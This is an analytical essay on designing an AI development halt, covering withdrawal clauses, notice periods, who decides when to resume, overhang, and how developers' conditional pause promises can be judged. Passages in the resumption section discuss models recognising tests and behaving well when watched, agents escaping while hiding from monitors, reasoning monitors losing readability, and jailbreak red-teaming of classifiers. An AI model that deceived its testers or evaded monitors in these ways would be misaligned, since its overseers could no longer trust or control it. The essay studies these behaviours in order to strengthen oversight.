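An AI agreement could close both gaps that North Korea used. A state that cancels its withdrawal notice should have to begin the full notice period again if it later decides to leave, and a state under investigation should stay bound until inspectors have finished. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons has a comparable rule that prevents a member involved in an armed conflict from leaving until the conflict is over.

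The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty without any such dispute over procedure. The treaty, signed in 1972, restricted American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. It had no end date, and its withdrawal clause also referred to extraordinary events. President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice in December 2001. He argued that the treaty stopped the United States from defending itself against terrorists and rogue states, and that the world had changed since the Soviet Union collapsed. He did not need to claim that Russia had cheated. A government could leave an AI halt on almost the same grounds, by arguing that it needed better AI to defend itself against an outsider's programme.

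Finke would include a withdrawal clause only because he assumes that an outsider could develop frontier AI. Otherwise he would leave it out, given the trouble over the two nuclear treaties and the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty. The naval treaty is an odd example, since after an initial term any member could end it for everybody by giving two years' notice, without a reason, and Japan did so.

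### How much notice to require

Finke bases the notice period on a scenario in which an outsider that was far behind obtains enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit and starts to build a data centre for them. The members need to be free to train again before the outsider catches up. He assumes that a run at the limit needs about one large American data centre. The fastest planned construction time for a data centre of about a gigawatt is 12 months, but one company completed a frontier facility in around four. He uses the shorter figure and recommends four months' notice. In an earlier study of 86 international agreements, about 28% had a shorter notice period.

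The calculation depends heavily on the limit. MIRI's limit is so much lower that an outsider might already own enough chips to reach it, or might quickly find a building for them. Finke warns that the figure would have to change if it became easier to build a data centre at the smallest restricted scale. He also assumes that members detect the construction as soon as it begins. If they took two months to detect it, their notice period would still be running when the outsider's data centre opened, though their existing lead might cover the delay.

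A short notice period for withdrawal helps members against outsiders but protects them less from one another. The draft by Scher and colleagues instead requires a departing state to give 12 months' notice and lose its large clusters. A state would gain little by leaving on those terms, so withdrawals would be rare. But the terms come close to allowing no exit at all, which may put off governments worried about sovereignty.

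One party's notice could instead release all of them on the same date, as in the naval treaty. Nobody could then gain a head start by giving notice first, but a single government could end the halt.

A long notice period can also outlast the government that wants to leave. President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, but under its rules he could not complete the withdrawal until November 4, 2020, the day after the election he lost. The United States rejoined 107 days later. Members of an AI halt would find a delay of more than three years hard to accept, because an outsider might overtake them within one year.

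### Who decides that it is safe to continue

Scher and colleagues list several possible conditions for lifting their limit. Alignment researchers would need a years-long record of solving problems, and experts would have to agree that methods for aligning superintelligence worked. The world would also need strong controls on misuse and a cautious, globally monitored development project. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a public statement that also called for "strong public buy-in". Neither list includes a way to measure expert agreement or public support.

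Governments could appoint a council of experts, but whoever chose the members could strongly influence its conclusion. An impatient government could appoint people who had always doubted the danger, and their agreement would formally meet the condition. Finke sees a further problem if the council has to estimate the overall chance of catastrophe. Governments may weigh unemployment against rogue AI differently from the experts, or be more cautious, and would then feel that the council had taken the decision away from them.

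He therefore considers asking the council narrower questions, as mathematicians do when they offer prizes for solving specific problems. It could ask for a mathematical proof that a system meets its safety requirements, or for a complete account of the concepts a model uses to produce its answers. Many developers think such a proof is unattainable, and nobody has yet turned the demand for a complete account into an agreed test.

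An existing safety test shows how a developer could satisfy the wording of a condition for relaxing a halt but not its purpose. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), as Finke recounts it, testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model give harmful answers to ten questions. They often succeeded on individual questions, but nobody succeeded on all ten. When the developers opened a similar challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. If an agreement had required only that no tester succeed on all ten, the first result would have been enough to raise the limit.

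Pachocki's milestone for OpenAI's proposed perplexity limit would be a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. He wants developers to specify what they must achieve before they pass a first limit, then set further limits in the same way, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* (2026). He expects current alignment checks to get worse as models improve, and models to recognise more often that they are being tested.

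*Monitor AI's Decision-Making Black Box* (Crouse, 2025) reports a July 2025 warning from researchers at several leading laboratories that models' reasoning might not stay readable. A replacement is therefore worth having, but its existence would prove little by itself. A company could present a monitor that caught every example of misbehaviour its own staff had planted. The monitor would also pass if the model knew it was being watched and behaved well throughout the test. Pachocki has not said who would judge whether a replacement works.

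OpenAI itself judged that it could resume training on October 1. After running its own escape tests and making repairs, it concluded that agents had no route to the internet that they could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, in words quoted by The Tribune. That is a modest standard, since a determined agent might find a route that was harder to exploit. OpenAI may well have been right to resume, but a rival would need more than its word. Finke encourages companies to adapt their existing conditions for releasing a model into sufficient conditions for continuing development. Companies could publish these before a halt began, when they would not yet know which wording would suit them.

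In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman doubts that any of this would be enough. He thinks nobody knows how to get strong evidence that resuming is safe, even if it is, and that nobody is likely to find out soon. If he is right, an accurate condition for resuming would keep the halt in place for a very long time, and one that could be met within a few years would have to rely on weaker evidence. Negotiators would then be choosing how much risk to accept, which is a decision for governments more than for scientists.

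### An example of a relaxation

In the agreement between Alder and Birch, the limit began at 10²⁶ FLOP and fell by half on day 180. It rises once a test for deception has worked on three successive models. Suppose that, two years after signing, Alder says it has such a test. The companies have agreed to follow the procedure below, which is invented for illustration.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
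| 0 | Alder applies for an increase and hands over its test and three models trained at the limit |
| 1 to 90 | For each model, one outside team secretly trains 60 copies to hide a goal and mixes them with 60 ordinary copies; a second team tries to find them |
| 90 | A panel votes. Each company has picked two members, and both have accepted the chair. An increase needs four votes out of five |
| 91 to 120 | Both companies register the chips and plans for their next large runs |
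| 120 | The limit doubles to 10²⁶ FLOP for both companies on the same day |
| 300 | Either company may apply for the next increase |

If the second team finds all 60 copies of a model that the first team made deceptive and flags none of the ordinary ones, the panel can be 95% confident that the test misses fewer than about 5% of such copies. The result applies only to the kind of deception the first team created, because a model that learned to deceive on its own might do it differently.

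Suppose Birch's two members vote no because they think the copies recognised the test. The vote is three to two, so the limit stays where it is. Birch's members then have 30 days to state what result would change their minds, and a new team has 60 days to run that experiment. If the test passes, three votes are enough. If it fails, Alder has to wait six months before applying again.

Birch can therefore delay a justified increase by about three months, but it cannot block one forever if the evidence convinces the chair. Alder gains nothing by refusing to cooperate, because the limit stays in place by default. Two governments would have more trouble finding a chair they both trusted, and a government that lost the vote could still withdraw.

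The companies also need a rule for bad news after day 120. They can lower the limit again within a day, but they cannot make Alder forget how to train the larger model or be certain that it has deleted every copy. As a precaution, they can keep each new model inside a monitored data centre until the next review.

### The rush when the limit lifts

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* defines *overhang* as the extent to which leading laboratories could quickly make their systems more capable if they wanted to and were allowed to. A halt can create an overhang because chips and ideas accumulate while large training runs are forbidden. Nobody knows whether progress would then resume at its old rate or capabilities would jump to the level they would have reached without the halt.

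In the example, doubling the limit only restores the original 10²⁶ FLOP. But if training efficiency has tripled each year, a run of that size after two years matches one of 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP at signing. Abolishing the limit would allow a much larger jump. Suppose the companies had enough computing power for runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at signing, and that this power has doubled every six months, as in Gan's main example. After two years, they could train with 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, 32 times what the limit allowed the day before. With the better algorithms, such a run would match one 144 times as large as the biggest they could do at signing.

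Without a halt, the companies would have covered that distance over two years, learning from several generations of models along the way. If the halt were lifted suddenly, they might cover it in a single training run. The first company to finish could gain a decisive lead, so both would be tempted to skip safety tests.

A known end date makes the rush at the end of a halt worse. Finke points out that developers who expect the agreement to lapse can spend its last months preparing, and that lobbyists will concentrate on the renewal decision. A condition tied to evidence gives developers no certain date to prepare for, although they would still be able to anticipate a successful test.

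The most direct remedy is to raise the limit in small steps with a gap between them. Doubling it each time would cover the 32-fold difference in five steps. Under the example's timetable, increases are at least 300 days apart, so the fifth would come more than three and a half years after Alder's first application. Limiting chip purchases during the halt would reduce the number of chips that have built up by the end. The Institute for Progress (IFP) proposes moving computing power and staff from dangerous research to serving customers and building applications. That would keep the chips useful, but a company could move most of them back to training once the limit rose, so the parties would still need a ceiling on each training run.

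A rush to resume AI development would be less dangerous after researchers have solved alignment than after the agreement has collapsed. After a collapse, the companies would have the extra chips and algorithms but not the safety methods the halt was meant to give researchers time to develop. The parties could require the limit to rise in steps over a year even if the agreement expired, but a government that had already withdrawn would have no duty to follow the schedule.

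## Whether accountability must mean racing on or shutting down

Before anyone can negotiate a halt, developers have to say on what terms they would stop. Critics often ask them only why they don't shut down if AI is as dangerous as they say. A chief executive who shuts down loses her customers, staff and influence while her rivals carry on, so if she refuses, she can blame them with some justification. Whether she agrees or refuses, nobody learns what she would accept if her rivals had to stop too, so nobody proposes those terms to them.

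Asking developers to choose between racing on and shutting down sounds severe but lets them off lightly. Hardly any board would approve a shutdown, and a company that has refused one has no further demands to answer. A company would find it harder to refuse a request to open its computing records next month, because its rivals' behavior is a much weaker excuse for keeping them closed. Similar false choices appear in arguments about how a company should treat its competitors, how a state should treat its rivals, and whether the public should punish developers or excuse them.

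### Race or stop alone

When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause regardless of what its rivals did, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Slashdot. His objection does not apply to a joint promise to stop, an idea Anthropic took up four months later, in June.

Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* satirises people who mistake every proposal for a joint pause for a proposal to stop alone. A supporter suggests talks with China, mutual inspection of data centres, an agreed red line for starting the pause and green lines for ending it. Each time, the opponent replies that China would race ahead while America stopped. The post quotes the activist group Pause AI, which is "primarily asking for an international pause, enforced by a treaty". It also quotes David Krueger, a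 speaker at recent protests, who wants company leaders to agree to a conditional pause first, then the United States and China, then everyone else.

The supporter in the dialogue says almost nobody wants a unilateral pause, which is a slight overstatement. A few advocates want a frontier company to shut down unilaterally. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wants a unilateral pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the intention is serious. Negotiators would then try very hard to reach an international deal. Development would resume only if they failed and China's government seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing.

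A developer can also take on smaller duties that it can manage alone. In one version, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead", the front-runner slows down and uses its lead for safety work without falling behind. The length of the lead limits how long this can last, but even modest rules can help. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, estimates that Anthropic's 14-day wait, if the company kept to it throughout, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. In the same model, Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks that figure is slightly too low.

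Duties can then grow as others join. In the example of five companies, stopping completely costs a company 3 units compared with racing, however many others have stopped, so each would rather leave it to the rest. Suppose instead that members start with a small duty, which increases each time another company joins. If k companies have joined and each gives up a share x of its racing, and the effects shrink in proportion, each member gets

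x × (2k − 5)

and each outsider gets 2kx. The shares in the table are chosen for illustration.

| Members (k) | Share of racing each gives up (x) | Each member gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | −0.06 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 5% | −0.05 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 25% | 0.25 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 60% | 1.80 | 4.80 |
| 5 | 100% | 5.00 | – |

Once there are two members, a third company gets 0.20 by staying out and 0.25 by joining. For a fourth, the figures are 1.50 and 1.80, and for a fifth, 4.80 and 5.00. Each does slightly better by joining because all the other members then give up more. The same comparison discourages members from leaving, provided the others' duties shrink again when one does. The first two companies lose by joining, but by less than 0.1 units each, which is little to lose if they expect the rest to follow.

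In practice, a single member might open its records to inspectors, three might cap the growth of their training runs, and five might stop. The margins are thin, and they depend on the assumptions that the companies are equal and that danger falls in proportion to racing.

### Dominate a rival or concede to it

Between states, the argument becomes a choice between winning and surrendering. Amodei wrote in September that not building AI deprives humanity of its benefits "or simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". In November he gave the same danger as one of his reasons for rejecting a pause. thezvi takes Amodei to mean a pause in which America stops and China does not, and wants him to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included all relevant parties. If Amodei still says no, his case must rest on his other reasons alone, which are the benefits of AI and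 his belief that developers can build it safely.

Carlsmith shows what the narrow choice leaves out, using invented probabilities. Suppose a country faces a 50% chance of human extinction if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. Let extinction be worth 0 to that country, a world it leads 1, and a world its rival leads v. Rushing is worth 0.5 and conceding is worth 0.4v, so a government that considers only those two options will rush. But if neither side rushes, and the resulting world is worth the average of the other two, going slowly together is worth

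0.9 × (1 + v)/2

This is more than 0.5 whenever v is above about 0.11. A government would prefer winning the race only if it thought life in a world led by its rival was hardly better than extinction.

The result depends on how much the extra time reduces the risk. If going slowly reduced it only to 40%, v would have to be above two-thirds. Carlsmith also points out that a government that doubts the danger may rush whatever its rival does, and he takes seriously the risk of unwisely giving ground to authoritarian states. However, he warns that governments that assume their rivals will race can cause the race they expect.

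If both sides capped AI capabilities just above the leader's present level, neither would have to concede future dominance to the other. But American officials value their lead as protection, so the cap would have to come with inspections good enough to replace some of that protection.

### Punish or excuse

Tech Trenches reports that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, has declared that Anthropic is not a safe laboratory. Defenders of the company answer that competition leaves a careful developer little choice. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* accepts part of each view. It argues that Kaplan's reasoning about unilateral promises was sound and that nobody had to lie. Its concern is that a sincere company still dropped its most important promise once keeping it became a disadvantage. If that is right, punishing Anthropic would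 not relieve the pressure on the next company, and excusing it would leave the public without the promised protection.

Officials can instead hold a company to account for particular decisions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign about OpenAI's nonprofit control, argues that the safety commitments state attorneys general obtained from the company cover the kinds of choices it made around the July attack. Those choices include how to test an untried model, whether to supervise it and how soon to resume. OpenAI's nonprofit would have to explain them, and an unsatisfactory answer could lead to a specific order without anyone demanding that the company close.

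Peace negotiators face a harsher version of the same choice. Leaders who expect prison have reason to keep fighting, while victims may find a blanket amnesty intolerable. Jack Snyder and Leslie Vinjamuri argued in *Trials and Errors* (2003) that prosecutors who ignore political realities risk causing more atrocities than they prevent. But Kathryn Sikkink and Carrie Booth Walling (2007) found that trials in Latin America had not generally weakened democracy or worsened human rights.

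Colombia's 2016 agreement with the FARC guerrillas used graduated penalties. Fighters could get amnesty for political crimes such as rebellion, but not for war crimes. Those who confessed to war crimes early and fully would spend five to eight years under restrictions outside prison, while those who confessed late would spend the same time in prison. A special court could sentence anyone it convicted without a confession to up to 20 years. An AI agreement could treat past incidents similarly, with light penalties for developers who disclosed them by a set date and heavier ones for those who waited.

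Such an offer also has to last. Charles Taylor, Liberia's president, resigned in August 2003 and took asylum in Nigeria, although a court in Sierra Leone had indicted him. Nigeria gave him up in March 2006, and the court later sentenced him to 50 years in prison. His victims got justice, but the next leader to receive such an offer had less reason to trust it. A company would also have less reason to trust an offer if a new government could cancel its terms after the company had stopped.

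The comparison fails because an amnesty covers crimes already committed, while the greatest harm from AI is still to come. Waiving penalties for future accidents would reward carelessness. Amodei would instead keep existing liability law and make companies pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they complied with AI regulations. Another difference is that a developer still has its models after it stops training, whereas a guerrilla army becomes less dangerous when it disbands.

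Competition authorities use leniency to encourage companies to confess. Under a US Justice Department programme revised in 1993, the first member of a cartel to report it can escape criminal charges. In 2016 the European Commission fined four truck makers a total of €2.93 billion for their part in a 14-year cartel, but a fifth, MAN, avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion because it had revealed the cartel.

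Suppose a cartel is worth 3 units to each of two members, the fine is 10, and investigators have a 10% chance of finding the cartel without help. If nobody confesses, staying in is worth 3 − 1, or 2. Now suppose the first to confess pays nothing and gives up the profit, which leaves it with 0. If a member thinks its partner will confess first with probability p, staying silent is worth

3 − 10 × (p + 0.1 × (1 − p))

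which falls below 0 once p is above about 22%. A modest suspicion is therefore enough to make confession the better choice. The parties to a halt could use this against joint cheating, for example by excusing the first company that revealed a secret training programme it had run with another.

But leniency works because cartels are already illegal, so the authorities have a penalty to waive. Training a frontier model is legal, so there is no penalty to waive. Leniency also breaks up agreements between rivals, while a halt requires them to keep one. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) discusses how antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause. If a court treated such a pause as a criminal cartel, a company that regretted joining could report the others and avoid punishment. A halt between companies would therefore need legal protection before leniency could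 help enforce it.

Neither comparison deals with money already spent. Alder has done nothing that calls for forgiveness, but it borrowed to build data centres that only a larger model would pay for, and it needs a way to stop without going bankrupt. Germany faced this problem with coal. A 2020 law let owners of hard-coal power stations bid for compensation in return for closing them. The maximum payment fell from €165,000 per megawatt in the first round to €89,000 in the last, and the state could eventually order the remaining plants to close without compensation. Owners could close on tolerable terms, but the terms got worse the longer they waited. An AI scheme would also need to limit compensation to data centres built before some past date, or companies would build more to claim the money.

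### When a third way becomes an excuse

A developer can also talk about any of these arrangements without halting its work. Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that if ways to verify a pause existed, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. Tech Trenches objected that one of those developers never will. If six other developers each independently had an 80% chance of agreeing, the chance of all six agreeing would be only about one in four.

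Other commentators were doubtful too. Fortune (2026) said the companies were unlikely to agree while three of the leading ones were preparing to go public. Singapore Law Watch carried an opinion article that called a coordinated slowdown impossible, and the Council on Foreign Relations described Anthropic's idea as "an extremely complex process of AI arms control". If they are right, Anthropic will not have to give anything up to keep its promise.

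A conditional promise can still be useful if others make a matching one. If all the leading developers published the same promise and named one another in it, each would satisfy the others' conditions, and they would all have to stop once they could verify it. However, Anthropic's statement doesn't name any other developers.

Talk of moderation can be just as empty. Amodei has written that Anthropic sought "a middle way" between not building AI and building it too fast. Almost any speed lies between those two, so the phrase excludes very little. When OpenAI proposed limits on superintelligence in November, the Canadian researcher Stephen Downes similarly called them a fancy way of saying there are no limits. OpenAI said the limits should evolve but did not say who could refuse to raise them.

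Some advocates think it is a mistake to negotiate with the companies. In *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares warn governments against any plan that needs Sam Altman's consent. They doubt that the heads of the leading companies are honest enough to make deals with. They also think Altman could do little good by closing OpenAI, since Microsoft and others might replace him and rival developers would continue anyway. They want governments to consult experts on chips, data centres and foreign compliance, and to give AI companies no vote or veto.

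They are right that the companies with the most to lose should not decide whether a halt happens. But they also want a globally coordinated halt, which governments would have to negotiate. An off-ramp for companies is compatible with this if it covers only the terms on which they stop. In Germany's coal phase-out, plant owners could bid for compensation but had no vote on whether the country would give up coal. The harder problem is that a government has to be willing to say no to companies, and the American government was not willing in early December 2026. Until that changes, American developers will have only voluntary duties, so it makes sense to demand better ones.

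Amodei's own position is unclear. He calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, but wants a regulator to be able to block training that poses an unacceptable risk to society (Mynavi News, *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱*, 2026). These views are consistent if the regulator blocks a few models while others go ahead. But if no developer could meet the safety standard, the regulator's individual decisions would amount to a halt. A government able to enforce those decisions could also enforce a domestic pause, so Amodei's claim that a pause is infeasible can apply only to other countries.

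How often a regulator would use this power depends on the law's wording. In October, a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress became public. According to Tech Trenches, it would have let only the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to halt a model, and only if there was an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of more than 50 people being killed or seriously injured. Evidence that a model was deceiving its testers might not meet that standard until it was too late. Lifland expects disputed judgements under any such law because the science of assessing these risks is immature, but he would still rather give the power to a government than trust companies to weigh the risks themselves.

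### Halt or catastrophe

Advocates of a halt sometimes present a false choice too. Yudkowsky and Soares write that if AI companies keep the authority to destroy the world, "then the world ends on full automatic". This makes anything short of taking that authority away seem pointless. Carlsmith disagrees. He thinks even limited or temporary restraint could make a meaningful difference, and that safety researchers should keep trying to make AI safe instead of working almost exclusively on restraint.

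Amodei argues that developers can make the risks of AI very small with the right choices, and he objects to comparing AI development to rolling "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. Lifland accepts that choices matter but thinks making the risks very small would require many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he expects the right choices to include an international agreement. The two men therefore disagree mainly about how long alignment will take, which is hard to see when the question is framed as a choice between a halt and catastrophe.

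Some people argue that AI without broad autonomy or general intelligence could still bring great benefits in medicine, science and government, and that people who became wiser with its help would make better decisions about whether to go further. Opponents of a halt often assume that the only alternative to superintelligence is stagnation, but Anthropic expects major changes even if models never improve on those of June 2026. A group of outside organisations found more than 10,000 serious software vulnerabilities in their first weeks of using its Mythos Preview model, and fixing them soon became harder than finding them.

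An attacker could use the ability in that example too, so stopping at today's models would leave today's dangers in place. It would also delay any cure that really needs a more capable general model. Nobody has worked out what share of AI's expected benefits would require models above any proposed limit, although this would be one of the most useful things for negotiators to know.

### Telling an off-ramp from an excuse

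Anthropic's June paper offers a good start on a test of whether a pause is credible. It says the pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. A staged halt needs a named trigger because a company can always claim that an undefined danger has not arrived. It also needs a date, because otherwise the company can put off the decision forever without appearing to have made one. Someone outside the company should judge whether the conditions have been met. The company should also accept some duty before anyone else joins, since otherwise each may wait for another to begin. It should lose something by delaying, as the owners of German coal plants did.

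The table applies these tests to Anthropic's conditional promise of June 2026 and the commitment in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30.

| Test | Anthropic, June | OpenAI, November |
|---|---|---|
| Named trigger | Partly: a verified stop by other frontier developers, none of them named | Partly: capability thresholds, with no numbers |
| Date | None | None |
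| Outside judge | Says a pause needs one but names nobody | None named |
| Duty before others join | Research on verification, and talks with other companies and policymakers | Would never build superintelligence in a way that surrenders human control |
| Consequence for delay | None | None |

Anthropic's promise is weaker than it first appears, because "we expect that we would" is only a forecast. The company is obliged to do research and hold talks, but neither slows development. To its credit, OpenAI made its commitment without waiting for rivals, but it would decide for itself whether a system surrendered human control, and it might not know until after building it.

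OpenAI gave good reasons for wanting something firmer. According to NDTV Profit, the company said it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether other labs followed comparable standards, and that its September pause had come at a "real competitive cost". Common standards would reduce that disadvantage, but rivals cannot match a commitment until they know what it requires.

Anthropic's September promise to admit outside evaluators does better on two of the tests, because the company did not wait for rivals and METR had started work by October 15. However, the promise only lets outsiders watch Anthropic and does not require the company to stop anything. The 14-day wait is more demanding and has a definite length, but The Straits Times reports only that Anthropic may increase it over time, with no date given. Tech Trenches adds that Amodei's essay mentions nobody outside the company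 who would check that staff were following it.

A company could also pass all five tests with a limit too high to affect its plans, so the limit itself needs separate scrutiny.

Anthropic could repair its June promise in a few sentences. For example, it could name six other developers, two of them Chinese, and offer to stop training above a set limit once four had signed and an auditor acceptable to all of them had confirmed their chip counts. It could promise to give the auditor its own chip records by March 31, 2027, whether or not anyone else signed. For every month it was late, it could add a week to its 14-day wait, and METR could track the delays. The joint stop would probably still need an antitrust exemption, but Anthropic could hand over its records and lengthen its own wait without one.
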